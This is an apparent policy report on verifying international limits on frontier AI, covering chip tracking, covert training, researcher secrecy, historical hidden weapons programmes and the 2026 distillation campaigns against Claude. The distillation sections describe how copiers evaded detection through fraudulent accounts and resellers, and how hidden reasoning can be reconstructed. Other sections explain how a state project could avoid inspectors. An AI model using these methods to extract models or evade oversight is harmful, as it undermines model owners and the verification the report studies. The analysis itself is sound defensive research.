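None of these methods shows what the chips are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that states can learn by themselves the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing and power, but can't reliably learn what the rival does with it. A government could therefore carry out a forbidden training run in a known data centre. Even the halt that Scher and colleagues propose would leave many AI data centres running existing models, so a site's size alone would not show that it was breaking the agreement.

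### How well the methods work

Researchers disagree about how well monitoring electricity use can reveal hidden AI projects. Wasil and colleagues argue that large AI operations would find it difficult to hide their energy needs, even in a concealed building, although they call the method "unproven in practice". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that electricity use is unlikely to reveal a project that spreads its chips over several sites. A site with 5,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes.

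Both can be right, because they concern sites of different sizes. Power monitoring and satellites work well for finding a single 217-megawatt site but poorly for finding a 6-megawatt one. Investigators can't choose which kind they will face, so MIRI's researchers prefer to track the chips from the factory onwards. Tracking chips would also avoid many pointless inspections, since data centres use more than 80 per cent of their power for work other than AI.

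Baker and colleagues take a similar view of satellites. They describe six approaches that could each provide substantial evidence of compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people who might reveal a violation. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspected hidden sites as supplements to these six, because a capable state could get around them. However, avoiding one method can expose a project to another. For example, hiding a project in an unusual building may require specialist contractors, who could reveal it.

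At known data centres, operators could record what their chips have done, and inspectors could check whether enough unexplained time remains for a forbidden run. The example run takes 145,000 chips for 2,400 hours, or about 350 million chip-hours. If a country had a million such chips running all year, the forbidden run would take 4 per cent of their time. Inspectors could not rule out such a run if their estimate of total use might be wrong by 10 per cent.

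Hidden computing power is a difficulty for methods that rely on external devices, which must infer what a chip is doing from measurements such as its power use. Baker and colleagues think these devices are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a fairly small amount of undeclared computing. Security features inside the chips could be more precise, but a state might not trust chips that a rival had designed or made, and the older chips already in use may have to be replaced.

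Most of the technical methods are also unfinished. According to Wasil and colleagues, customs checks, financial intelligence and satellite monitoring already exist, but location tracking and automatic reporting need considerable research. The MIRI researchers estimate that fitting secure devices to existing chips would take one to three years, and that making enough new chips with stronger security to replace the old ones would take two to five.

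Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and include rapid progress in algorithms and little loss of efficiency when developers train a model across many sites. But nobody has yet tested a complete system against a state trying to defeat it, so five years is an informed guess.

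A government that wanted a verified halt sooner would have to rely on inspectors with much more access. The inspectors could count chips, install cameras and make sure the chips weren't moved. The MIRI researchers think such inspections could often replace the missing technology, but this requires far more consent from the countries being inspected.

### Moonshot's banned chips

American export controls need the same kind of enforcement as safety rules, so they provide a recent test of whether a government can find chips held by groups barred from having them. The United States bars companies from selling Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to Chinese firms.

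Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of breaking the rules. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his statement that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models".

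Some later accounts made this sound more certain. In an interview published by CFR, Chris McGuire said the White House had stated that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand. Kratsios had said only that it was "likely" Moonshot used the Thai chips for training, and he didn't name K3 in that sentence. He said separately that Moonshot built K3 by distilling an Anthropic model. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House.

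The Information, a technology publication, gave a different account of the training, citing people familiar with the matter. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of that report, *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, Moonshot combined chips from at least two Chinese cloud providers because neither had enough Blackwells. This doesn't contradict Kratsios, who mentioned servers that Moonshot had acquired as well as the chips in Thailand. Moonshot may have broken Chinese rules too. In *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, Ferreira (2026) writes that the company circumvented both China's import controls and the American export controls.

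Kratsios made his accusation six days after the release. American officials may have known earlier. They had been examining whether companies were using a loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, and a memo in May had reaffirmed the ban on selling Blackwells to Chinese companies. But they did not prevent Moonshot from completing K3, and Kratsios does not appear to have explained how they found out.

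The accusation couldn't undo the result either, because Moonshot published K3's weights for anyone to use. About a week after Kratsios's statement, Asianet Newsable reported that the company was looking for more Blackwell chips to train a larger successor. McGuire proposed cutting Chinese developers off from American computing power, including American chips in other countries. By November, Tom's Hardware was reporting that Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips, so enforcement may have begun to work several months after Moonshot had benefited from the violation.

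This case supports the objection. The United States has some of the world's best intelligence agencies and a strong interest in Chinese AI, yet Moonshot obtained the chips and finished its model. Moonshot was also easier to investigate than a covert project would be, because it had a public product, customers and known suppliers.

But the controls did hinder Moonshot. Its engineers had to improve the connections between separate data centres, and it ran so short of chips that it stopped accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of the launch. The joint American and British assessment still put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. The export controls gave American officials no right to inspect data centres in Thailand or China, whereas a treaty that both countries had joined might have.

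### Many small sites

Moonshot's reported use of separate data centres is an example of decentralised training, in which developers train one model across several sites. This is difficult because chips have to exchange large amounts of data during training, and connections between sites are slower than those inside one building. Google had already trained its Gemini models this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites public estimates that Google used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips each, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips, spread over several data centres.

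Training across dozens of small sites would be harder. When the MIRI researchers wrote in 2024, developers had mostly trained their largest models in one or a few data centres, and wider distribution had worked only in smaller experiments. The researchers still expect it to become practical for states, and give the example of a run across 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. They argue that a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford such a run if using separate sites raised the cost by 30 per cent.

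At 5,000 chips per site, the run in the earlier example would need 29 sites, each drawing 6 to 7.5 megawatts. Hundreds of ordinary data centres are larger than that. Clusters of 1,000 chips would be even harder to identify. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that a site of this size, which draws about 1 megawatt, has no power signature that outsiders could recognise. Between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres are at least roughly that size, and large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also have steady loads.

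Decentralised training therefore makes a project harder to detect from satellite and power data, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. The project still has to obtain about 145,000, probably more if the slower connections waste some of their capacity. It also has to find staff, contractors and equipment for every site. Baker and colleagues expect chip tracking and whistleblowers to remain useful when a project divides its chips like this, but satellite images and inspections to become much less useful.

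Tracking chips depends on knowing where they came from, which is harder when a country makes its own. Customs officers and foreign sellers don't see chips that never cross a border. Wasil and colleagues propose inspecting the chip factories, but that requires the country's consent. Supply records are therefore most useful against countries without an advanced chip industry, and less useful against China, the country that opponents of regulation usually worry about.

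For now, China's own supply is limited. Asianet Newsable reports that Beijing has discouraged companies from using Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip, in favour of Chinese designs. But customers for the large Chinese servers that frontier models need have reportedly waited up to six months. A state project could get its servers first, though it would take chips from companies that might complain or fall visibly behind. This obstacle will shrink as Chinese factories produce more.

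Chips that companies have already sold are another gap. Engineers could attach a secure device to an existing chip to report its location, but someone would first have to find the chip, so the MIRI researchers want governments to start tracking chips well before any agreement.

### Smaller runs for the same result

Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a project needs. Barnett and the MIRI researchers both cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. The amount of computing chips can do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

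The table applies these rates to the example run. The second and third columns are for a project that keeps using the same chips, and the last is for one that can obtain new chips that follow the trend.

| Years from the start | Chips needed | Power with the same chips | Power with improving chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145,000 | 217 MW | 217 MW |
| 1 | 48,000 | 72 MW | 45 MW |
| 2 | 16,000 | 24 MW | 9 MW |
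| 3 | 5,400 | 8 MW | 2 MW |
| 4 | 1,800 | 2.7 MW | 0.4 MW |

If the trends continue, a training run that needs an enormous data centre today would fit into a fairly ordinary one within three years. An agreement that monitored only large sites would gradually stop working. To keep preventing the same capability, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, which would be more expensive and intrude on many more people.

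How much this helps a rival depends on whether the leaders are still advancing. Under a rule that only slows them slightly, a covert project that reproduced a three-year-old model would still be far behind. The leaders would also benefit from the better algorithms and have more chips to run them on. Under a halt, however, the leaders stay where they are while the compute needed to match them falls, so covert projects become harder to detect. A halt is also the case in which opponents of regulation have their strongest argument.

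A halt might also slow the trend. The factor of three comes from a period when companies and universities around the world were working on better algorithms and publishing many of their results. A covert project would have to make more of the progress itself, particularly if the agreement restricted research as well as compute. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three every two years rather than every year, the power needed for the example run would fall below 10 megawatts after about five and a half years with the same chips, instead of just under three.

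However, a project with AI systems that could do research might progress faster than the historical rate. The MIRI researchers warn that automation could quickly reduce the compute needed. The table's projection could therefore be wrong by years in either direction.

### Experiments too small to find

Whether a covert project could improve its algorithms depends on how much compute the research itself needs. Barnett, who works at MIRI, studied 36 innovations that developers used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total compute its experiments used and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many would have been possible under different limits.

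About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible under a limit on total computing equal to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. One of the innovations that needed less computing was the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, which its inventors trained on a machine with eight much older Nvidia chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computing to test because they performed the same calculations more efficiently, although some of these still needed many chips.

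*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts this limit at around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in less than four days at 40 per cent of their full speed. They would use about 10 kilowatts, as much as nine American homes. The paper calls a cluster of this size "effectively undetectable", on the grounds that no known method could reliably find all such clusters in the world.

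Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress very much. He thinks the same is true of American export controls, because rival states already have enough hardware for this kind of research. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a covert project's need for chips will always reveal it. It comes from an organisation that wants to halt frontier AI, so Barnett had no obvious reason to make enforcement look difficult.

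But the result doesn't mean that a team with eight chips could have produced half of recent progress. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so he left out failed attempts and most later tests on larger models. The 36 successes also came from many different research groups, and a small secret team couldn't know in advance which ideas would work. It could learn from published research, but an agreement might restrict that too.

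On the other hand, the researchers he studied had little reason to save compute. With fewer chips, they might have run smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones earlier. So the published figures are lower than what the researchers used, but may still be higher than what a careful team would need.

The study also leaves out later stages of training, such as the reinforcement learning that developers now use heavily. Barnett thought in 2025 that innovations in these stages might need less compute, though he noted this could change as companies spent more on reinforcement learning. His study also leaves out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which may have needed much larger experiments.

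The main reply is that developers still have to test their ideas at scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in larger ones. It also cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that several of the most important innovations had different benefits at small and large scales. A team that tested only small models could therefore choose the wrong methods and waste its one large training run.

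Research has also been using more computing power. Barnett found that, excluding innovations that took almost no computing, the total computing behind each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue until 2028, a typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, which would take those chips about a month at 40 per cent of full speed.

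This makes research easier to detect than Barnett's main result suggests, but still not easy. A thousand H100s draw about 1 megawatt, which is too ordinary a load to identify the chips by, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Investigators would have a better chance of tracing the purchase, although a thousand chips would be less than a thousandth of the H100s Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024. Tests on ten or twenty times as many chips would be easier to find, but nobody outside the companies knows how often developers need tests that large. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the public evidence doesn't establish how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

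A covert project could probably do much of its early research without its use of chips or power revealing it. It would be most exposed when it gathered enough chips for a large training run. If the run took 100 days, other governments would have that time, plus the time spent obtaining chips and preparing sites, to find the project before it finished the model.

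## Hiding the people and the outside connections

A covert project that needs few chips still needs people who know what to try, and some of them may reveal it. The project may also leave traces if it uses other developers' models, data and research, but it may fall behind without them.

### How many people can do the work

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher of MIRI considers tens of thousands of people a reasonable estimate for the size of the workforce. The count ranges from thousands, if it includes only the technical staff of frontier companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer and chip-company employee. An intelligence agency could keep a list of tens of thousands of people, though it couldn't watch them all closely.

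A single project needs only a small part of this workforce. According to Qian, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. But DeepSeek could hire openly and learn from other companies, so a covert project of the same size would probably make slower progress.

Scher also guesses that a worldwide ban would reduce frontier research effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, because investors would withdraw and most people would obey the law. If 30,000 people did this work before the ban, the remaining effort would equal that of 300 to 3,000 people. That might be enough for a serious project if one government brought them together. A government that breaks the ban also removes much of the deterrent for its researchers, who needn't fear its courts.

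### Where researchers go

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, found that most Chinese-origin researchers stay in the United States. They started with 675 authors from a random sample of papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of them, 100 had taken their first degrees in China and were studying or working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

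This suggests that a Chinese project would struggle to bring large numbers of researchers home, whether it worked openly or in secret. It is much weaker evidence that China is short of researchers. Chinese institutions accounted for 11 per cent of the sampled authors in 2019 and 28 per cent in a similar sample from 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang think more of the best Chinese researchers now stay in China rather than going abroad. A Chinese state project could therefore recruit mostly at home, where foreign governments would find it harder to notice.

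A few people can also make a large difference. One of the ten who went back, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K3.

### What secrecy costs in speed

A covert project can't advertise its jobs, and it can't tell candidates what the work is until it trusts them. It has to turn away good researchers who might talk, and it will lose others who want a public career. Of the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States, 40 are professors, whose reputations depend largely on publishing. Researchers who join can't ask outside colleagues for help. If managers keep teams apart so that nobody knows too much, one team may waste months on an idea that another has already tried.

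No one appears to have published a measurement of how much this secrecy slows AI research. The loss from not publishing may be small, because leading companies already keep many of their methods private and still advance quickly. A secret project also has no customers to serve. But unlike those companies, it can't recruit openly, and its employees have to hide where they work.

Suppose a project would take M months in the open, and secrecy reduces its pace by a share s. The time it loses is:

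H = M × s / (1 − s)

If secrecy cut the pace of a two-year project by 10 per cent, the project would take 2.7 months longer. A 20 per cent cut would add six months, and a 40 per cent cut would add 16. These percentages are invented, but they show that a moderate slowdown could delay a project by about as long as the whole American lead over China.

### How people give a project away

Eight of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's paper target covert projects. All have some precedent, but there is no public record of anyone using them to find a secret frontier AI project. The table gives a precedent and a weakness for each.

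| Mechanism | Precedent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers | An American financial regulator gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010 | Someone inside must want to talk |
| Watching known researchers and organisations | Intelligence agencies already intercept messages and study financial records | It misses people nobody thought to watch |
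| Searching for unknown projects | Agencies have searched for secret weapons programmes | AI research leaves fewer physical traces |
| Interviewing researchers and officials | Chemical-weapons inspectors have the right to interview staff | People can lie |
| International search warrants and inspections | The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections that a country can't refuse | No country has ever used this right |
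| Leaders telling staff to report violations | A CIA director gave such an order in 1973 | The leaders may have ordered the project |
| Lie detectors | The CIA and NSA require these tests for their staff | Scientists haven't established that they work for screening |
| Sting operations | Police use them against drug dealers and terrorists | They catch only people who accept outside offers |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective of these, but Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. However, these methods need no new technology, so governments could use them long before they had secure monitoring devices for chips.

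A project is harder to hide when more people know about it, because one informant can be enough to expose it. If each person who knows has the same independent chance of exposing the project in a year, its chance of staying secret for the year is one person's chance of keeping quiet that year, raised to the power of the number of people. The table shows the results for three hypothetical levels of risk per person.

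| People who know | 0.1% risk each | 0.5% risk each | 1% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 300 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

A project of 300 people could therefore be fairly safe or almost certain to leak, depending on each person's risk of leaking, which nobody can measure well. Those risks also aren't independent. A government would choose loyal staff, but an accident or a purge might turn many of them against the project at once. A single informant may also fail to convince anyone.

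Researchers can expose a project without saying anything if they suddenly stop publishing or disappear from public life. Sheehan and Zhuang traced where all 100 people in their sample worked six years later, using only public sources such as LinkedIn and personal websites. An intelligence agency could do the same for tens of thousands of researchers and look for any who had disappeared.

But many researchers go quiet for ordinary reasons, such as joining a company that doesn't publish. If an agency tracked 30,000 people and 5 per cent of them went quiet each year, it would have 1,500 innocent cases to examine. If a covert project hired another 200, they would make up only about 12 per cent of the total. The agency would do better to look for groups, such as twenty specialists from one city who stop publishing within a few months. It could then check whether they shared an employer or received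 unexplained payments. A project could avoid much of this scrutiny by hiring students with no public record, though training them would take time.

### What a project gets from outside

A project that never contacts other developers would go without several things that speed up AI research. The most obvious is access to a leading model, which can write code, explain methods and produce examples for distillation. Others are rented cloud computing, which saves a project from building its own data centre, and published research and free software, which save it from solving problems that others have already solved.

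Specialised data may be becoming more important. Companies use it in post-training, when they improve the behaviour and skills of a model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Qian cites an estimate that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024, and would take 55 per cent by late 2026. Chinese companies still buy specialised training data, and a covert project might want to as well.

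A covert project's outside connections differ in how much they reveal about it. A model provider can record every request, and a cloud company or data seller can try to identify its customers and trace their payments. Reading a paper or downloading free software carries little risk of exposure. A covert project would therefore probably keep using papers and free software long after it had stopped buying data and services.

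### How companies detected copying in 2026

The distillation campaigns of 2026 are the best recent evidence on how visible an outside connection is. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. ChinaTalk gives a still larger figure from September. All these numbers are Anthropic's own claims.

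| Company accused | Date of the claim | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September | 151 million |

The two Alibaba figures may overlap, so we shouldn't add them together.

Other American companies made similar accusations. Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. This gives the companies' claims some official support, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies'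 data.

Chinese commentators dispute the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". These points concern whether copying is wrong and why Anthropic complains about it, but they do little to show that the copying didn't happen.

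The June figures help explain why these campaigns are hard to spot. The 28.8 million exchanges, spread over 45 days and 25,000 accounts, average about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily produce. Anthropic therefore has to find out which accounts belong together, and it describes looking for similar prompts, matching payment methods, related internet addresses and activity that rises and falls together. Linking accounts is difficult when companies use resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed copying with requests from unrelated customers.

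Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and matched information in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

This supports the claim that outside connections leave traces, but it is weaker evidence than one might think from the numbers. Public staff profiles helped Anthropic identify Moonshot, and MiniMax's public product plans helped confirm its campaign. A covert project would have neither, so Anthropic might discover that someone was copying Claude without learning who it was. We also know only about the campaigns that Anthropic noticed. On the other hand, the Chinese companies risked little more than losing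 their accounts, so they had less reason to be careful than a project whose discovery could bring sanctions or an attack.

People also reveal secrets when they use AI for ordinary work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher on a state programme who used Claude to help write quarterly progress reports. The researcher hid the names of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins, but the reports still revealed the nature of the work. A covert AI project whose staff used a foreign model for their paperwork could expose itself in the same way.

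### How much the countermeasures help

American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block requests that look like distillation. Anthropic claims a reduction of 90 to 99 per cent, but that may still leave copiers with a lot of data. If that reduction applied to the number of exchanges, a campaign of 151 million would shrink to between 1.5 million and 15 million. Even the lower figure is ten times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

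According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI says that testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. This shows that one method of attack has become harder, but it doesn't measure how much real copiers still obtain. ChinaTalk also describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly when researchers trained them on these reconstructions.

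Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, independently tested defences that change what a model shows its users and found most of them ineffective. Removing the written reasoning cut the copy's mathematics score from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent but did not affect its ability to write code. Copiers can check code by running it, so they have less need to see how the model arrived at it.

Restricting access to a model seems to work better than banning individual accounts. Anthropic reports that seven Chinese laboratories have run campaigns since February, all against models that anyone could use. It reports no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't available to the general public. In May, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, but the operator was back within days.

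The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation bypasses the measures American companies take to protect their models' weights from theft. Blocking distillation also doesn't stop a state from stealing the weights, and a state that has them doesn't need to send the model millions of requests.

### When a state enforces silence

A state can choose staff it trusts, tell them in advance what to say to inspectors, threaten those who talk and reward those who don't. These measures make inspectors' interviews and whistleblower rewards much less effective, particularly if staff believe the work is legal and patriotic. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but a family has to leave the country before it can benefit.

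The strictest ways of keeping researchers quiet also slow research the most. If the state lets researchers live at home and attend conferences, they can work fairly normally but have many chances to talk about the project. Moving them to a closed site makes talking harder, but their disappearance may attract attention, and fewer good researchers will want to join. A large country with many researchers of its own could probably manage these problems better than a small one.

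The chance of exposure also grows with the length of the project. In the earlier example, a project of 300 people with a 0.5 per cent annual risk each has a 22 per cent chance of staying secret for one year, but only about a 5 per cent chance of staying secret for two. If strict secrecy makes the project take twice as long, it must halve each person's annual risk to keep the same chance of staying secret until it finishes.

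### When a project cuts itself off

A project that rents no computers and sends no requests to foreign models can't appear in a company's logs. But it also loses the gains from copying those models, which IFP estimates at about six and a half months for China's developers.

However, open weights make isolation much less of a handicap. A covert project can run a published model on its own chips and distil from it as much as it likes, without anyone else seeing. A project that started from a model as strong as Kimi K3 would avoid years of work and lose only some of the advantage of using the best models.

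The supply of good open models may not last. If Chinese companies have relied on copying American models, better defences against distillation would make their published models fall further behind. A rule restricting new releases would have a similar effect. But governments can't recall weights people have already downloaded, so a covert project could still start from the best model published before the rule took effect.

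### When AI does the research

Automated research is a more serious problem for the reply than silence or isolation, because it makes a project harder to detect and could make it faster. AI systems don't need salaries or public careers, and a project can copy them instead of recruiting people. In the earlier example, if automation cut the number of people who knew about a project from 300 to 50, the project's chance of staying secret for a year would rise from 22 to 78 per cent.

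Scher argues that most AI research currently needs both human experts and compute, but that sufficiently capable AI would remove the need for the experts. Investigators would then have to rely on finding the chips. That could be difficult because running an AI system takes relatively few chips, although a project would need more to run many copies and test their ideas.

Automation also makes some monitoring easier. Inspectors could read everything that AI systems write on known chips, whereas reading everything that human researchers write would be much more intrusive. This wouldn't help with a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest challenge for verification.

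Much therefore depends on whether a covert project can build, steal or download an AI system that is good enough at research. Scher suggests preventing developers from building such systems, for example by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and testing the finished model's research ability. But he notes that no test can yet establish the most a model can do, and he doubts that companies' security could stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model. The limits would have to take effect before anyone published a model that could do the research.

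## Whether secret programmes were found in time, and what finding them changed

There is no public record of a secret frontier AI project, but several governments have hidden weapons programmes that needed large buildings, unusual equipment and thousands of staff. Other governments eventually found these programmes. Discovery protects a safety rule only if governments find the project before it succeeds and then act on what they find, and they have failed at both.

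### Iraq's enrichment programme

Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons. To check this, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. The inspectors saw only the areas that Iraq had declared, which covered little more than a quarter of the site, as Thorne (1992) recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. In 1982, Iraq began secret work there on enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the kind that bombs need. Davis and Kay, who both took part in the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the programme came to employ 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

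Iraq's main method of enriching uranium used powerful magnets to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. The United States had used it in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned it, so Western experts didn't expect anyone to try it again. Davis and Kay call this a "major prewar intelligence error". Iraq rejected another method partly because it feared that buying the supplies might attract attention. To avoid suspicion, it also ordered large magnet parts from Europe in rough form and finished them at home.

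The main plant, at Tarmiya, had a 175-megawatt substation, not much less than the 217 megawatts in the earlier example of a covert training run. But analysts during the war thought the site might make centrifuges or missiles. They learned how important it was by luck. An American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out.

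Inspectors who visited in May 1991 noticed that the site had far more power than it needed to make transformers, its declared purpose. During their visit, an Iraqi engineer fled the country and described a huge enrichment project. Aerial photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs and moving them. On 28 June, inspectors arrived at a military camp without warning and photographed about 100 trucks carrying the equipment away, while Iraqi security men shot at the inspectors. Iraq admitted the enrichment work on 7 July.

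Uncovering Iraq's programme therefore took nine years and required Iraq's defeat in a war, a defector and inspectors with sweeping powers. In September 1991, the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* listed foreign-made enrichment equipment that inspectors had still not found.

But Iraq had not succeeded either. Only eight of the 70 separators planned for Tarmiya's main building were working when the war began. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, Iraq declared about 1.3 kilograms of enriched uranium from its two sites, at average levels of 3 and 7.2 per cent. The plant was meant to enrich uranium to above 90 per cent. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

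### Syria, Iran and the Soviet Union

Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, in about 2001. American satellites photographed the building, but Syria had disguised its shape with extra walls and a false roof, and analysts couldn't tell what it was for. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor that September, shortly before it could start operating.

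Iran began digging large underground halls for centrifuges at Natanz in about 2000, and an exiled opposition group revealed the site in August 2002. Iran began building a smaller plant inside a mountain at Fordow in about 2006, and the American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009. Neither plant was enriching uranium when it became public.

The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme, in about 1973, soon after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. It employed tens of thousands of people and looked like a civilian organisation that developed medicines and vaccines. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory and killed more than 60 people, but officials blamed contaminated meat and many outside scientists believed them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director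 of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

| Programme | Start | Discovery | Years | What revealed it | State of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspections after a war, a defector, aerial photographs | 18 to 30 months from enough material for a bomb |
| Al Kibar | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs from inside | Nearly ready to operate |
| Natanz | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 | An exile group | Under construction |
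| Fordow | About 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Intelligence agencies | Under construction |
| Biopreparat | About 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A defector | Already developing weapons |

These delays depend on which start and detection dates one uses. The detection dates for Natanz and Fordow are when the sites became public, but intelligence agencies knew about Fordow earlier. Iran had started working on centrifuges in the mid-1980s, so the delay for its whole enrichment programme was about 17 years. The table also leaves out any programme that nobody has found, which probably makes detection look faster than it is.

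The nuclear record still offers some support for regulation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that no country has acquired nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement under which most countries renounced them; North Korea left the treaty before acquiring its weapons. IAEA inspectors missed secret sites in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, but other governments discovered these programmes, or the countries abandoned them, before any produced a weapon.

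According to Baker, the IAEA finds suspicious sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, which he considers irreplaceable. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on such tips too. After Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, many countries gave the IAEA wider access, including visits to many kinds of site at 24 hours' notice. No country is known to have built a secret plant for making nuclear fuel or bomb material under these stronger rules, so the rules are almost untested.

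### Why biology stayed hidden for longer

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why states manage to limit some weapons and not others. It compares technologies by their distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and their integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. If military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more access. If the technology is also widely used, that access may reveal military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement.

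| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | In wide use? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | No | Limits that satellites could check |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Limits without inspections |
| Nuclear technology | No | No | Intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Yes | A ban without an inspection system |

Civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart in both nuclear technology and biotechnology. For example, a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. But biotechnology is used more widely. A country has few nuclear plants, and they are mostly separate from the rest of its economy, so it can admit inspectors without revealing much else, but someone inspecting a biotechnology company might learn how it makes its most profitable drug.

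The properties Vaynman and Volpe used to explain treaties also help explain how long programmes stayed secret. An unexplained reactor stands out because reactors are rare. Fermenters are common, and the same machine can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so Biopreparat could hide its work inside a real industry. The comparison rests on only one biological programme, though, and the ban on biological weapons gave nobody the right to inspect it.

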